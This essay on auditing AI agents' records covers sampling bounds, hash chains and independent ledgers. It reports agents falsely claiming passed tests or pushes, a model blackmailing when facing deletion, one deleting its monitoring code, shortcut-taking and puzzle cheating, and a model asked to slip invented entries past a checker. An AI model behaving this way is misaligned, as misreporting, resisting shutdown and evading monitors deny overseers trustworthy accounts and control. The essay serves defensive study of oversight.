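The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the audited party never invents an action, because agents do claim actions they did not take. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports on software work with the logs of their sessions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the only commands in its log were text searches of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but its log contains no push command. The agents may have made these claims by mistake.

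In both cases the log showed that the report was false, so Zhao's assumption could hold for logs even if it fails for reports. The falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts give some reason to doubt that it is safe even for logs.

The corollaries still rule out the same claims if the record may contain invented entries, because an auditor who could not exclude a hidden violation before still cannot. But the proof that one exception is enough no longer works if only the audited party supplies the evidence for that exception, because the action may not have happened.

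State C is vulnerable to this. The gateway record shows that someone sent tx-23, but the account is shared, and the link to the agent comes from the agent's own log. If that log entry could be false, an employee might have sent the file and added the entry to blame the agent. The verdict would return to undecidable until an independent record identified the sender.

An invented entry is more likely to make the agent look good. Suppose a company claims that its agent tested every software change in March, and the agent's log contains a test for each one. Zhao's model assumes that logged events happened, so it accepts those tests as real. Without that assumption, the auditor needs a record from the machine that was supposed to run them. Dai and colleagues therefore compare a harness's record with a second ledger in both directions, to find both omissions and additions.

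The proofs also assume that the other writers are independent. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, but they work for the company whose claim is being examined. For an outside evaluator who suspects the company as a whole, all three logs come from one party, and the proofs cannot rule out that the company falsified them all.

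The corollaries also give only necessary conditions for supporting a claim, so satisfying them does not make the claim true. If the agent could send files through a website that bypasses the gateway, the auditor could match every logged delivery to a grant and still miss a violation. Someone has to check how the systems connect before treating the gateway's log as complete.

Zhao did not test the method, so there is no evidence yet on how often auditors would apply it correctly. That evidence is needed to justify using the method in practice, though not for the proofs. Zhao proposes a test that would start with complete records containing known violations, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign the shortened versions. The test would measure how often auditors reach the right verdict, how often they wrongly call a claim contradicted, and how long each check takes.

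### Evidence for five kinds of claim

Different types of claim require different evidence. In the table, an authentic record is one that the party under examination could not have forged.

| Claim | Refund example | Least evidence to support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened | The agent paid this order twice | An authentic record of both payments that ties them to the agent | A complete payment record with at most one payment |
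| It never happened | The agent paid no order twice in March | A complete payment record for March that covers every route the agent could use | One authentic double payment by the agent |
| How often it happened | The agent paid twice in 1% of refunds | Records of all refunds, or of a sample drawn by a known method | The same records, with a clearly different rate |
| Why it happened | The agent paid twice because of the ten-step limit | Repeated reruns from just before the third refund order, with and without the limit | Double payments that are just as common without the limit |
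| It would happen again | The agent would pay twice after another timeout | Repeated runs of the same model in similar conditions | Runs in which the agent almost always checks the account first |

Estimates of how often something happened need a margin of error. Claims about causes and future behaviour usually need new runs, because even a complete log records only what happened under one set of conditions.

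### Why did the agent do it?

Before the refund agent resent the payment, it reasoned that checking the account would use up a step. The ten-step limit is therefore a plausible cause of the double payment. But the agent might have resent the payment even without the limit, and the transcript can't rule this out because it contains no run without one.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. Its creators found that failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs, so someone who read only the failed runs could easily blame poor verification for the failures.

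Their alternative is to restore the agent and its environment to a point before the failure, change only the part of the agent's history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. Researchers can correct an earlier error, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment they describe, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them word for word as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A reader could not have determined the size of this effect from the original transcripts alone.

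Reruns from a saved state can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored several copies of each. When the tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states. When they failed 20% of the time, the runs differed in 20 states. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed all the differences. The test used a fixed program instead of an AI model, and the final scores never changed, so it is unclear how much this problem would distort conclusions about a real agent.

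Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use reruns to measure how well AI models diagnose failures from full transcripts. Their test simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. The diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The researchers restore the state before that step and let the original agent continue five times from the new action and five times from its old one. The score is

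causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the old action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the old, causal repair is 60 percentage points. Subtracting the old action's success rate matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help.

On 62 failures that the agents made repeatedly, the best of 13 diagnosing models scored 51.3 points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The models had the whole transcript in every case, so a complete record does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Older tests compare a model's answer with a label that someone assigned after reading the transcript. Canale and Soulis cite research in which always blaming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on such tests. In their own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last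 step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. A manager could prevent the second refund by checking the account before step 7, but the lost confirmation at step 6 would still be part of the explanation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer to measuring causes. It reruns a step many times, measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, and divides responsibility between steps that interact. So far it has been validated on artificial cases with known answers.

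Motive is harder to establish than cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating AI models, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. The deletion looks the same in the log whether the model was trying to make a program faster or to escape oversight. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough in the first case, but a model trying to escape oversight would look for a way around it.

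The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers found more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when it faced deletion. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. This ablation (removing one element and rerunning the test) shows that the instruction had a large effect, but it does not explain the remaining 18%. The ten cases were chosen to argue that bad actions often have benign causes, so they can't be used to estimate how often this is true.

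Its investigation of the model Kimi K2 Thinking shows how researchers can gather evidence about a model's motive. The model had to add an automatic check to a software project and save the change, but existing errors in the project blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the errors instead of fixing them. If it was avoiding work, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. When the researchers asked the model about the situation from an outsider's point of view, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which made a misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

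The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see and expected it to hide more after taking the shortcut, but it didn't. This is weak evidence that the model didn't know, because it may have suspected a test or failed to see how the choice could help it. *Model Incrimination*, which studies six such environments, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody has direct access to a model's reasons. It too found no good evidence that Kimi thought it was acting against the user's wishes, and warns that flaws in the tests limit confidence in that result.

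Similar experiments can help establish whether a behaviour would recur. In the post's experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and prompting rarely stopped it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. A prediction based only on the puzzles would have overestimated how often the model cheated against people.

Outsiders can run these experiments only if someone has preserved the starting conditions. The post lists the message history and a snapshot of the agent's files as the minimum, and outsiders also need access to the same model. Even then, they may not be able to restore external services the agent used. To test the refund agent fairly, they would have to simulate a payment system that accepts an order, loses the confirmation and returns a timeout.

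## What can be estimated when only some runs are shown?

One double refund refutes the claim that an agent never pays twice, but a customer or regulator usually also wants to know how often it does. Zhao's method doesn't cover sampling, so it can't estimate that rate. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly because so many people don't respond to surveys.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 runs of an agent and shows an outside evaluator 200 of them. In ten of those 200, the agent breaks the developer's rules. The obvious estimate is that it breaks them in 5% of all 1,000 runs. The reliability of this estimate depends much more on how the developer picked the 200 runs than on how many it showed.

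### Between 1% and 81%

If none of the 800 hidden runs contains a violation, the true rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. If all of them do, it is 810/1,000, or 81%. These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest rates that fit the data when the evaluator assumes nothing about the missing part. The economist Charles Manski introduced this approach in 1989. If c is the share of runs shown and p is the violation rate among them, then

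c × p ≤ true rate ≤ c × p + (1 − c)

With c = 0.2 and p = 0.05, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.81. The gap between them always equals the share of runs not shown, here 80 percentage points. The bounds would be the same if a developer showed 200,000 runs out of a million, with the same 5% rate.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning to a New York Times/Siena poll. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 took part. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. The paper's formula, which also allows for the people who didn't respond, gives about 49 points.

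That is very pessimistic for an election poll, since people who hang up on pollsters probably don't all support the same candidate. It may be less pessimistic for an AI developer, which can read a transcript before deciding whether to show it.

Even wide bounds can settle some claims. In the example, the record contradicts the claim that fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation and supports the claim that at least 10% are clean, but it cannot settle whether fewer than 5% contain a violation. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) makes the more general point that data may rule out many values even when they cannot identify a single one.

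*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) notes that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative. An evaluator can narrow them by making assumptions about the hidden runs, and should show how much each assumption narrows them.

| Assumption about the 800 hidden runs | Violation rate across all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 81% |
| Violations are at most four times as common as in the 200 shown | 1% to 17% |
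| Violations are at most twice as common | 1% to 9% |
| Violations are equally common | 5% |

Facts about the whole set of runs are better than assumptions. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) show how researchers can use such facts to tighten bounds when they know little about how the sample was selected. Suppose the violation is a double payment, and the payment provider confirms that only 300 of the 1,000 runs used the payment tool. If 120 of those are among the runs shown, at most 180 hidden runs can contain a double payment, so the upper bound falls from 81% to 19%.

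### When the evaluator can ignore the gaps

Data are missing at random if, given what the evaluator can see, the chance that a run is hidden does not depend on what the hidden part contains. Otherwise, they are missing not at random. Rubin (1976) used the missing-at-random condition in *Inference and Missing Data* to work out when analysts can ignore the process that caused the gaps.

"Missing at random" does not require the developer to show a balanced selection. Suppose half of the 1,000 runs are short and half are long. The developer shows 150 short runs, 3 of them with violations, and 50 long runs, 7 of them with violations. The rates are 2% and 14%. If the developer ignored violations when it picked runs within each group, the evaluator can weight the two rates by the groups' true shares:

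0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 14% = 8%

The raw figure of 5% was too low because the developer showed too few long runs.

Weighting doesn't help if the developer left out the most embarrassing runs within each group. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work showing that it can even increase the error. The evaluator can't tell whether this happened by studying the 200 transcripts more closely because, as Molinari points out, the observed data cannot refute the assumption that data are missing at random. So the evaluator has to know how the developer selected the runs.

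The way runs are selected can also make an agent look worse than it is. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI searched for signs of intrusion, so an estimate based on the runs it found would overstate how common intrusions were across all runs.

### If the evaluator draws the sample

In the simplest case, the evaluator draws the sample at random. Every run then has the same chance of being hidden, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines as "missing completely at random". The estimate is 5%, and the selection can make it wrong only by chance.

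A confidence interval measures how much difference luck could make. The formula in most textbooks gives 2.0% to 8.0%, but Brown, Cai and DasGupta show that it is unreliable, especially for rare events. With 592 trials and a true rate of 0.5%, an interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time does so only 79% of the time. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(X + κ²/2) / (n + κ²) ± (κ√n / (n + κ²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + κ²/(4n))

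Here X is the number of violations (10), n is the number of runs drawn (200), p̂ is the observed rate (0.05), and κ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2.7% to 9.0%. The formula assumes that the 200 runs come from a very large pool, so the exact interval for a pool of 1,000 would be slightly narrower.

The same 200 transcripts and 10 violations therefore give a range about 6 points wide if the evaluator drew the transcripts, and 80 points wide if the developer picked them by an unknown method.

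### How mild selection does damage

A developer doesn't have to hide every bad run to mislead an evaluator. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error in a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of runs shown, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across all runs, and ρ is the correlation between being shown and containing a violation. The equation holds however the runs are selected, as long as the evaluator classifies the runs shown correctly.

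Suppose a developer shows an evaluator 200 of an agent's 1,000 runs. Of the 1,000 runs, 100 contain violations, but only 10 of those are among the 200 shown. The evaluator therefore estimates a violation rate of 5%, when the true rate is 10%. Clean runs were about twice as likely to be shown as runs with violations, yet the correlation between containing a violation and being shown is only −0.083. The error equals this correlation multiplied by 2 (the square root of the ratio of unshown to shown runs) and by 0.3 (the standard deviation of the violation indicator across all runs), which gives −5 percentage points. A random sample of about 35 runs would have a typical error of the same size.

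Larger samples can make this worse by giving false confidence. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and saying so in a large election survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400. With the same correlation, an estimate from 100,000 transcripts out of 10 million might be only as accurate as one from about 400 chosen at random.

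### When the evaluator finds nothing

Now suppose that none of the 200 transcripts contains a violation. If the evaluator drew them at random from a large pool with a true rate of r, the chance of drawing only clean runs is (1 − r)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/200. This is the rule of three: after n random trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about

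3/n

For 200 runs, the limit is 1.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

If the developer chose the 200 runs, p is 0 and the worst-case bounds run from 0% to 80%. Without a random draw, the developer would have to show 985 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to 1.5%. *Missing data as data* makes the similar point that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence than hearing the same from 10%.

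Finding no violations also means little if the evaluator would have missed one in the transcripts. When a drug is reported to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. An evaluator of agents has to ask how thoroughly the search terms and AI judges check for violations, and whether the transcripts still contain the entries that would reveal one.

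### Gaps inside the runs

Suppose each entry in a transcript has a 0.9 chance of surviving, and the evaluator can recognise a double payment only by seeing both payments. If losses are independent, 81% of double payments (0.9 × 0.9) remain visible. The share is smaller for violations that take more entries to recognise, falling to 59% for five entries and 35% for ten.

If losses are independent, the evaluator can correct for this. In the random sample, 10 visible double payments suggest a true count of about 12.3 (10/0.81), which raises the estimate from 5% to 6.2%. If the evaluator found no double payments, the upper limit rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

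The losses often depend on the agent's behaviour, with unusual behaviour making a gap more likely. An agent stuck in a loop produces a long transcript that may exceed a size limit. An agent that overloads a system may crash the software that records its actions, and engineers who respond to strange behaviour may reset the system and wipe its logs. The missing multi-call replies in SWE-agent's records also depended on what the model had done.

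A high survival rate for entries then gives little assurance that the records of runs with violations survived. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs has 20 entries, and 50 of the runs contain a violation. The developer could lose all 1,000 entries from those 50 runs and still truthfully report that 95% of the 20,000 entries survived.

### Is a refusal bad news?

If the evaluator asks for the other 800 transcripts and the developer refuses, the evaluator might infer that the unseen ones look worse than the first 200. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published an argument that supports this kind of inference.

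Suppose many developers have violation rates spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and each knows its own rate and can prove it without expense or effort. Evaluators assume a silent developer has the average rate of all silent developers, which is 5% if nobody discloses. Every developer below 5% then has a reason to prove its rate. The silent ones now average 7.5%, so those between 5% and 7.5% disclose as well. This continues until only the worst developers are silent, and evaluators can infer a rate of about 10% from silence.

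The argument depends heavily on disclosure being free. Suppose staff must first remove customers' personal details and trade secrets, and the cost to each developer is equivalent to a 2-point rise in the rate evaluators attribute to it. The process then stops at 6%. Developers above 6% stay silent, and evaluators attribute the group's average of 8% to each of them. A developer at 7% could lower its attributed rate by only 1 point by disclosing, which is not worth the cost. If the cost is equivalent to 5 points, no developer discloses and evaluators learn nothing from silence.

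In practice, sharing records is also harder for some developers than for others. A developer that serves hospitals may have excellent records that it cannot share, and an evaluator may not be able to distinguish it from one that is withholding bad records. The argument also holds only if evaluators know that the developer has the information. A developer that deleted the 800 transcripts, or never checked them for violations, cannot prove what its violation rate was.

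Evidence from other fields suggests that withholding results isn't always a bad sign. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

A developer's refusal to share the remaining runs can justify some suspicion, but it does not change the worst-case bounds. Evaluators can make a refusal more informative by making it easier for the developer to agree, for example by accepting transcripts with names removed or by reading the transcripts at the developer's office. If the developer still refuses, privacy is a less convincing explanation.

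### What to ask for

An evaluator should first request a count of all runs, including any that crashed or that someone stopped early. Without the total, nobody can calculate bounds on the violation rate. When 10 of 200 transcripts contain violations, the rate across all runs is between 1% and 81% if there were 1,000 runs, and between 0.1% and 98.1% if there were 10,000.

The evaluator should draw the sample. The developer supplies a list of run identifiers, the evaluator picks 200 at random, and the developer hands over those transcripts. If the developer cannot produce some of them, the evaluator can bound the violation rate by assuming first that none of the missing runs contain violations, then that all of them do. For example, if the developer produces 190 transcripts and 10 of those contain violations, the rate in the sample is between 5% (10 of 200) and 10% (20 of 200), before accounting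 for sampling error.

Random samples are inefficient for finding rare violations. If only 5 of the 1,000 runs contain one, a random sample of 200 will miss all five about a third of the time. A targeted search is better for this, but the developer has to state which records it searched, what terms and dates it used, how many runs matched, and how many of those it handed over.

The evaluator can also combine the two methods. Suppose a search of all 1,000 runs returns 50 matches, and 30 of them contain violations. The evaluator then reads a random 150 of the other 950 runs and finds none. By the rule of three, at most about 2% of those 950 runs, or 19, contain a violation. The total is therefore between 30 and 49, a rate of 3.0% to 4.9%. The evaluator has still read only 200 transcripts, but the range is much narrower than the 2.7% to 9.0% from the simple random sample.

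These methods assume that the developer's list includes every run, so the evaluator should check the list against a second source, as METR did with 100 messages in the Hugging Face case. For the refund agent, the evaluator could draw 100 payments at random from the payment provider's records and look for each one in the developer's transcripts. If all 100 are there, the rule of three implies that at most about 3% of the agent's payments are missing from the transcripts. The test can't detect missing emails or other actions that never reach the payment provider.

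## Can an outsider tell whether a record is complete and true?

Random sampling protects an evaluator from a developer that picks flattering runs, but not from transcripts that are wrong. If the refund agent's harness omitted every timeout from its transcripts, an evaluator could read 200 randomly chosen transcripts and never learn that payments time out. To find such an error, the evaluator needs another source to compare the transcripts with, and usually doesn't have one.

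Dai and colleagues built a benchmark called Hearsay to measure how well an outsider can tell whether a record is complete and true. They call a record hearsay if the harness that ran the agent is its only source. By that standard, all sixteen of the agent frameworks they audited produce hearsay, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three keep a log that the harness only adds to, which is a little better, but the harness still writes it.

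An AI model did the audit by reading each framework's source code, and it had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and was slightly more generous on the other. Human reviewers sided with the first model on that one, but they did not re-check the other fifteen. The code is public, though, so anyone who knows of a counterexample can point to it.

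### What a seal can show

Suppose the refund harness seals its transcript with a hash chain. If someone later changes "timeout" to "declined" in the entry for step 6, the check fails. But if the harness never wrote an entry for step 6, it links step 7 directly to step 5, and the check succeeds.

Dai and colleagues tried this with aider, a harness for programming tasks. They added a hash chain to its record and then made aider falsify the record in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a closing statement, which the model had never written, that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records. The omissions illustrate Zhao's point that a valid seal can't establish completeness, and the inventions show that it can't establish truth either.

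A signature on a finished log also can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed, as Nian and colleagues point out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a design that stores fingerprints of an agent's log on a blockchain. If an intruder takes over the machine, the design can expose changes to entries written before the takeover, but it can't guarantee that later entries are true. An evaluator therefore needs to know when the company sealed the log and who controlled the machine before and after.

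Numbering the entries in a record can help reveal omissions if something other than the harness assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes witnesses outside the agent that number every model call, tool call and message that passes through them. If entry 6 then disappears, an evaluator can see the jump from 5 to 7. An action that doesn't pass through a witness never gets a number, so leaving it out of the record creates no gap.

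### Gaps that nobody planned

The programming harness SWE-agent discards some of a model's replies, so its records can be incomplete without any tampering. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, it produced 19 incomplete records. The model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) are missing from the saved records. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls in replies that contained more than one call, which SWE-agent doesn't allow. Another 14 included a setting that SWE-agent rejects, and the researchers could not explain the last two.

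For most of these calls, the harness had refused the whole reply, so the calls had no effect on the software the agent was working on. The gap would matter little to someone studying what the agent changed, but much more to someone studying what it tried to do, such as an evaluator counting failed attempts to cheat.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. By a somewhat stricter count, Dai and colleagues found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. Anyone who used these records to compare how often the models make invalid calls would miss the most calls from the model that makes the most of them.

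Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from one harness, SWE-agent. Still, an outsider with only a single record couldn't have known whether it was one of the 33.

### How well do readers judge a record?

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could notice that something is wrong with a record. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate faults from real incidents at companies, and six come from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each harness twice on each task with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, for 140 runs of up to seven minutes each. They repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 84 runs on three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

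Three AI models then read the records of the first 140 runs, one at a time. With each record, they got two items that the benchmark produced independently of the harness: the output of a failing test before the run, and a list of the code changes made by the end of the run. Each model had to list the agent's steps, identify the fault in the software, and say whether the agent had fixed it and whether anyone had altered the record. It also had to quote the passages that supported its answers. Volunteers did parts of the same work.

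| Reader | Named the fault | Quotes it called corroborated | Quotes that were corroborated | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The first column shows that the records are useful. When the models saw only the final code, they named the fault in at most 17% of runs.

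The next two columns concern the evidence behind the answers. A quote counts as corroborated if it comes from anything other than the agent's own words. In the refund run, the payment tool's confirmation of $80 would count, but the agent's "Refund of $80 issued" would not. A fixed rule labelled each quote according to who or what wrote it, and the readers also labelled their own quotes. All three readers overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points.

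This overconfidence seems to be real. The researchers had predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points on the GPT-5.5 runs, and the gap was 30 points. Five volunteers checked the rule on 100 quotes and agreed with it on 82. When they disagreed with the rule about who had written a passage, they were usually stricter, which would widen the gap.

The standard is also lenient, because the harness saves the tool outputs and could have changed them. Only 16% to 22% of the quotes came from material written outside the harness, all of it in the two items that the benchmark supplied. Those items help establish what was wrong with the software and what the final code looked like, but any account of what happened in between depends on the harness.

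For the last two columns, the researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 records, either removing an item, rewriting one or inserting one that never happened. To avoid testing readers on obvious changes, they refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, down from 84% at the start. So the detection rates apply to fairly careful alterations.

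Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged 42% of the clean ones. Some of these false flags seem to have been caused by placeholders that the researchers had substituted for repeated text to shorten some records. Larger alterations were no easier to find. Claude Sonnet 5 caught about half of all alterations, whatever their size.

Two of the three models had particular trouble detecting omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 39% of omissions and 66% of insertions, while DeepSeek flagged 22% and 80%. The aider experiment gave a similar result when the researchers asked the models directly whether each record was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, labeling 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of the 14 honest ones as unfaithful.

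The false claim that all tests had passed was easier to catch, at least for a reader looking for it. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it in all 14 records when the researchers asked whether the record was faithful. When they asked only what had happened in the run, the model quoted the false sentence in all 14 cases as the agent's own report. Evaluators mostly ask what happened, so the second result is probably closer to normal practice.

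### Ninety-four flags

Detection rates can make a model seem more useful for checking records than it is. Suppose an evaluator asks Claude Sonnet 5 to check 1,000 records, 100 of them altered. It flags 49 of the altered records and 5% of the 900 clean ones, which is 45. Of its 94 flags, 49 are correct, and it misses 51 altered records.

The share of flags that are right is

a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

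where a is the share of records that are altered, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For the same 1,000 records, the four readers would do as follows.

| Reader | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Altered records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 49 | 52% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 463 | 85 | 18% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 229 | 49 | 21% | 51 |
| Human panel | 127 | 37 | 29% | 63 |

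These figures get worse as alterations become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 records are altered, Claude Sonnet 5 raises about 54 flags, about 5 of them correct. An evaluator who acted on every flag would accuse about ten innocent record-keepers for every guilty one.

A clean verdict is also weak evidence that a record is unaltered. Of the 906 records that Claude Sonnet 5 leaves unflagged in the first example, 51 (5.6%) are altered. Any given record had a 10% chance of being altered before the check, so a clean verdict reduces the risk by a little under half.

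A reader like this can still help decide which records to investigate first, since a flagged record is about five times as likely to be altered as one picked at random. But adding more readers may not recover many of the 51, because some omissions may leave no trace in the text for any reader to notice.

### A second account of the same run

Alternatively, something other than the harness can record what happens. A harness can't run an agent without calling the model and acting on a computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded both. Their sandbox, the closed environment where the agent worked, logged every request to the model, every reply, every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this log or bypass it to reach the model.

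A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record was invented or rewritten. Suppose that in the refund run, the harness leaves out the timeout at step 6 and adds a manager's approval. The program detects the omission because the ledger contains the timeout message sent to the model, and it detects the invention because the ledger contains no approval.

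The comparison needs a few exceptions, because harnesses also write harmless text that never goes to the model. In an early test on records from DeepSeek's runs, the program found 109 of 115 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions. But it flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. It flagged one after they added more exceptions, but that figure is hard to trust because they had already seen the records.

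The GPT-5.5 runs were a fairer test, because the researchers fixed every rule and exception before those runs took place. The program found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 for SWE-agent's missing tool calls. To test whether the rules were too lenient to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different runs, and the program flagged all 199.

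At these rates, the program would find 97 of the 100 altered records in the earlier example, where Claude Sonnet 5 found 49. The program raised no false alarms on 84 records, but it might still raise some on 900. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.6%, which would mean 32 false alarms. Even then, three-quarters of the flags would be right.

The researchers later added the other two harnesses under the same rules. The program flagged none of their 56 clean records for inventions and found 52 of 56 alterations. On six of the clean records, the omission check flagged long files that the harness had stored in shortened form. This is a real difference between the two accounts, but it wouldn't worry an evaluator.

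They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to put one invention in each of 100 records without the program detecting it. The original rules caught 65. The other 35 all exploited one weakness, which the researchers fixed after the first 50 attempts. The revised rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but they also flagged a few clean records from one harness that the original rules had passed.

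Giving the ledger to a reader is no substitute for the mechanical comparison. The three models named the fault about as often with the ledger and the record as with the record alone. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger helps show that the agent wrote them but not that they are true.

### What the second account can't see

A ledger records only what passes through the points it monitors. In the refund run, it would contain three refund orders, a refusal, a timeout and a confirmation, exactly as a faithful transcript would. Their agreement would show that the harness had reported the run faithfully. But neither would show that the first payment had gone through and the buyer had $160, because that payment was completed inside the payment company's systems.

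Some false information can enter both accounts. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. The log of messages to the model then contained the false result too, so it could not have exposed the falsehood on its own. The log of processes still showed that the test program had ended with an error. This exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

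However, the process log records less than the message log. It shows whether a program ended in an error, but not what the program printed. The checks missed two alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs. One was in a final test result that the harness had never sent to the model, so the ledger had no copy of its text.

The method also assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest, since that person could rewrite the ledger. The best protection is a copy held by someone else. The model provider stores the calls it receives. For the main GPT-5.5 test, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so the rest had no outside confirmation.

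That protection disappears when a developer tests its own model in its own sandbox, because the developer controls the harness, the ledger and the provider's copy. Comparing the three can still expose a faulty harness, but it does little to detect a dishonest developer.

All of these results come from one team and from programming tasks that lasted seven minutes at most. An agent that works for days across several companies' systems has many more channels that a second account would need to cover. The experiments support using a second account to check what one program wrote about a short run on one machine, but building one into a working product is a separate problem.

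### When only the text is left

Sometimes an auditor has neither a record nor a ledger. For example, a company may have several agents write a report together, then paste it into an email that doesn't show which agent wrote which part. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues ask what an auditor can still recover from such a text. Their evidence comes from implicit execution tracing, a method that Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Only the Final Text Survives*.

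The method works only if the operator gives each agent a secret key before the run. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of likely ones. The key slightly changes the probabilities of these tokens, so the agent favours some of them in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the finished text and scores each stretch against every key. Where the best match changes from one key to another, a different agent probably took over.

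In groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Two AI models that guessed from the text alone got 19% to 32% right, only slightly better than chance. Existing watermarking methods, adapted so that each agent had its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so most of the improvement over guessing comes from giving each agent a key.

Knowing who wrote each passage is less helpful for working out which agent caused a failure. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and had an AI model identify the agent responsible, using three different procedures. Without the keys that recover who wrote each passage, the model was right at most 4% of the time. With them, it was right 22% to 24% of the time, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were intact. It identified the exact step that went wrong in at most 15% of cases. The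 keys clearly help, but the method is still wrong more than three-quarters of the time, which is too unreliable for assigning blame.

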